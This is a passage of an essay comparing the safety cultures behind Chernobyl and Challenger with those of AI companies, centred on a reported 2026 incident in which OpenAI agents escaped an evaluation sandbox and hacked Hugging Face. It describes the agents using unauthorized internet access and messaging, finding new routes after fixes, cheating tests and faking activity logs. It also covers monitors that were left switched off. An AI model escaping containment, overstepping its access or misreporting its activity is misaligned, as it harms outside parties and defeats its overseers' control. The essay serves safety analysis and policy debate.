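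Perrow also worries that talk of culture can conceal who made a decision. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, discussing the launch of Challenger, another of the Overview's main examples. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had argued that NASA's staff gradually came to accept departures from safe practice as normal. Perrow replied that engineers had objected to the launch, and that managers overrode them and told them to take off their engineering hats.

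Both explanations seem to apply to Chernobyl's control rods. According to the IAEA's group, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the rods became dangerous would never arise, which is a matter of culture. But the authorities had approved a reactor that failed many Soviet design requirements, and no regulator was strong enough to make the designers correct it. Better attitudes among the plant's staff would not have fixed either problem.

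Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside can answer part of this criticism because they don't rely on culture alone. An audit team that reports directly to the board, for example, gives someone other than the chief executive a source of information and some influence. This is close to Silbey's own suggestion that competing centres of power within organizations can make technology safer.

Kroll and colleagues write that, to be effective, an official critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when others saw their dissent as a formality. The Overview's story of the overruled risk officer illustrates the same point.

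### Whether a better safety culture prevents accidents

Comparing many plants is a better test than studying one disaster, and Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared nuclear power plants in the United States in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite that study and four others as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. They suggest that safety culture surveys could give early warning of trouble, and that organizations should try to change how managers behave and make decisions. If that is right, Silbey's complaint about blaming low-level workers applies to how companies often use the idea of safety culture, not to the idea itself.

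A correlation of this kind would support the Overview, but not very strongly. The causation could run in either direction, since people at a plant with few problems may well rate its culture more highly. Ratings also depend on who is asked. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* found that managers almost always viewed the culture more positively than the people doing the work, so a company that surveyed mainly its managers would probably get a flattering result.

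The harder problem is that catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure safety by counting them, so they have to use more ordinary measures of performance. These can mislead, as BP's falling injury rate did. Even a long record without a catastrophe may be weak evidence of safety. Silbey describes how Scott Sagan used declassified archives to find out why the United States had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident. He found repeated near misses and little learning from them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off without a nuclear detonation. The bomber was flying as part of a backup system meant to ensure that the United States could always retaliate.

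Besides a correlation, the Overview's advice requires a company to know how to improve its safety culture, and research on this seems to be at an early stage. In a review for the US nuclear regulator on evaluating attempts to improve safety culture, the US national laboratory PNNL called for more attention to how organizations create and strengthen a safety culture.

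## Whether the lesson carries over to AI companies

In 2026 several people urged AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry, more as a model to copy than as a warning. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October opinion piece in Live Science, Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as "hostages of one another". If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies could act sooner on their own, as the nuclear industry did.

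A shared reputation is less certain to make companies police each other. An AI company could respond to a rival's accident by stressing how different its own technology is, as Western nuclear spokesmen did after Chernobyl.

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, made a more specific proposal in The Atlantic. According to an AFP summary of his essay, Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he wants AI companies to have redundant safeguards, as aviation and nuclear power do, so that an inevitable human error does not lead to disaster. This is the Swiss cheese model again, and a single shared cause could still defeat all the safeguards, as something like that did at OpenAI in July 2026.

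### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

During an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their abilities accurately. The models were supposed to hack targets inside an isolated environment. Nobody had told them to attack another company, but they went looking for the answers to the test.

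Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from the company itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) reaching the internet without permission, and that at least one was using an unauthorized message channel. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

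OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service. Its security team fixed the problems it knew about, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not realize that agents were communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had called in the FBI before the two companies spoke.

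OpenAI may also have received a more general warning. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* reproduces part of a Financial Times article, for which the newspaper spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. They described increasingly aggressive training methods in a race against Anthropic, and some said OpenAI had been told this could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". The newspaper, as quoted by The Stack, explained that earlier tests had shown models could escape their environments and attempt real damage. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how specific the warning was or how far up the company it went. Firmer evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which now says that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

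### Comparing it with Chernobyl

OpenAI does not compare the incident with Chernobyl, so the comparison that follows is an independent one.

The most obvious similarity is that both accidents happened during a test, with some protections off, while the people in charge misjudged the state of the system. The disconnected emergency cooling made no difference at Chernobyl, but the missing protections at OpenAI probably mattered a great deal. The company later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. It also had monitors that read the models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

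OpenAI had to let the models attempt attacks to measure how well they could do it, but it had no obvious need to stop watching them. Several layers of defence were missing for the same reason: the company had not extended them to all its internal evaluations. Adding another safeguard to its public products would have made no difference.

A closer likeness is the way warnings got lost. Chernobyl's operators never learned what the 1983 tests had shown about the control rods. At OpenAI, one team's observations in May did not inform the decision to resume testing in July. In both cases somebody in the organization, or in the wider industry, had seen the problem, and the people deciding whether to carry on did not understand it. (This doesn't fully excuse the on-call staff, who had an alert in front of them in June.)

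The Overview's advice about a questioning attitude fits OpenAI better than it fits the Chernobyl operators, because a cautious person had different options in each case. In Unit 4's control room, pressing the emergency shutdown button probably set off the explosion. OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation on 27 June and would have lost some time and results.

Unlike a reactor, OpenAI's models were pursuing a goal. By 8 July, three days after the security team began closing the routes it knew about, agents had found new ones. A reactor does not develop a new flaw in response to a corrected control rod. In the Swiss cheese model, holes in the layers of defense line up by bad luck, but a capable AI agent may search for them. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. So an AI company has to worry about the habits it trains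 into its models as well as the habits of its staff.

The harm was limited, and nobody was hurt. According to Axios, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident is good evidence for the Overview's claim that AI developers should expect accidents, and it is more serious than the reversed reward at OpenAI years earlier because it harmed an outside company. It is not evidence that such accidents will be catastrophic, though it makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

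OpenAI admitted its part within two days of the alert, much faster than the Soviet authorities, who left the control rod flaw out of their account. However, Hugging Face had already published its own account and involved the FBI, so OpenAI's part might have come out soon anyway. Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

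Commercial rivalry is the difference that matters most for the Overview's argument. Newport, who is sceptical that the model "went rogue", takes the Financial Times report to mean that OpenAI relaxed its safety practices to catch up with Anthropic. If he is right, the incident can't replace Chernobyl as an example of an accident that happened without competitive pressure. It looks more like the mixed case the Overview describes, where competition further weakens an already weak organization.

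### Normalization of deviance

One incident says little about where AI companies are heading. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a broader argument without using Chernobyl at all. "Normalization of deviance" is Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of unsafe practice that she described at NASA. It does not require anyone to be reckless or dishonest. Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with three accidents:

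- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers who urged caution had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.
- Past success gives false assurance. NASA's engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's rubber seals for years, and every flight that survived it made the next one easier to approve.
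- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who could act on it, simply because of how an organization divides its work. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019.

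According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies now show all four at once. The companies compete with each other, and so do their governments. They treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Safety researchers have left several of them, complaining that products came before safety. The companies also write, carry out and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

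Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". The same facts would fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions, and a full record of normalization exists only after the disaster. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end badly. Perrow similarly criticized investigators for never looking at the plants that had no accidents.

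The Hugging Face incident fits structural secrecy well but is weaker evidence of normalization. Only two months passed between the first unauthorized message and the break-in, and some of the people involved seem to have missed what the signs meant rather than gotten used to them. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation run might be an exception, but a single decision can't show a gradual change.

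Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at how AI companies revise their safety policies to tell whether they are learning or normalizing deviance. If they are learning, revisions should follow new safety evidence, and the thresholds that trigger precautions should become clearer or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company relax its rules when rivals do should become more entrenched. Outsiders can check this because the companies publish their policies.

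Barkett and colleagues have not carried out the test, and the early signs are mixed. According to KQED, the AI Safety Index, a regular assessment by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, which looks like normalization. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models in the July incident might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause. OpenAI later paused some training, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company is rewriting its safety rules because of the incident. These steps look more like learning, provided the new rules are stricter and OpenAI follows them.

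The test may be hard to apply. AI companies release models so often that a new safety finding and a rival's launch can easily fall in the same month. A company might also loosen a rule for a good reason, such as evidence that the rule addressed the wrong danger. Researchers would need to check why a company changed a rule, as well as when and in which direction.

### How AI companies differ

Engineers can measure how far a rubber seal has eroded, but Barkett and colleagues concede that AI failures are more diffuse, and that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or just how the system normally works. Fortune (2026) separately reported that METR, which measures how long AI models can work on their own, could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, because the model tried to cheat so often. Barkett and colleagues think this difficulty increases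 the danger, because people can't correct problems they can't see. But it also makes their theory harder to apply, because people can only drift away from a norm if there is one. Barkett and colleagues answer that where no mature standard exists, whatever companies usually do becomes the standard.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that AI failures can sometimes be explained. OpenAI could read much of the agents' reasoning afterwards and reconstruct events almost day by day, whereas investigators still disagree about what triggered the Chernobyl explosion. Such a reconstruction depends on models writing down their reasoning and leaving honest records. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

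AI companies also talk about their risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. The main developers have large safety teams, and researchers publish widely on how AI could go wrong. Barkett and colleagues accept that this limits their analogy, but they argue that awareness does not prevent normalization while the organizational structures behind it stay the same. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

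The history favours their reply, at least in part. Engineers objected to the Challenger launch, and Soviet specialists knew about the control rods, but neither group had a way to use that knowledge to stop anything. OpenAI's changes since July bear on this problem. The company promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it would give OpenAI something like the Andon cord that its researchers suggested in 2019. Its value will depend on whether staff use it when a deadline is close.

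Kroll and colleagues make the opposite objection, rejecting the claim that AI is too novel for established safety methods. If they are right, the Overview overstates the gap between AI and older technologies, but its organizational advice becomes easier to apply. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI supports them, because passing on warnings, monitoring tests and deciding who can stop a test are familiar problems in any hazardous industry. The unfamiliar problem is a system that searches for ways around its controls, which is closer to a matter of security than of preventing accidents.

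### Outside oversight

Barkett and colleagues conclude that a strong internal culture is necessary but will not work without independent oversight. They would like something similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents independently of both the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full. Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, with more modest requirements:

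- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. It does not require outside audits.
- New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027 and has no audit requirement either.
- Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have annual independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

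California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. In New York's version, described in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside an evaluation and increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the models were in an evaluation. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so the other two would probably not have required a report either.

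Excluding evaluations makes some sense, because developers test models to provoke bad behaviour and would otherwise have to report it constantly. But the exclusion only works if a test stays inside the test environment. Soviet rules left a similar gap by not requiring Chernobyl's staff to consult the nuclear regulator about their test. If reports are due only after an injury, regulators may also never hear about near misses, which they could learn from before anyone is hurt.

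Other parts of the laws might have helped a little. Illinois will require large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and California already has a similar rule. A summary would have mentioned the signs seen in May only if its writers had heard about them. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover these evaluations, but an annual audit could easily have missed a warning that was six weeks old when the break-in began.

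The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). This leaves a gap for internal models, and an internal model that OpenAI never released did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach.

California's rules may change. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked the state to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Its proposal targets conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. That would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face, though perhaps not the unauthorized internet access in May. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according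 to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Outsiders largely need the companies' permission to investigate them. After a meeting at the White House, AI executives said they would bring in outside analysts as part of a commitment to regulate themselves. OpenAI had already let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the July incident, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observations in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how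 well the company had responded. Those are the main questions about organizational risk, and the answers available to the public so far come mostly from OpenAI. In 1986, the IAEA's advisory group similarly relied on the Soviet delegation's account of Chernobyl.
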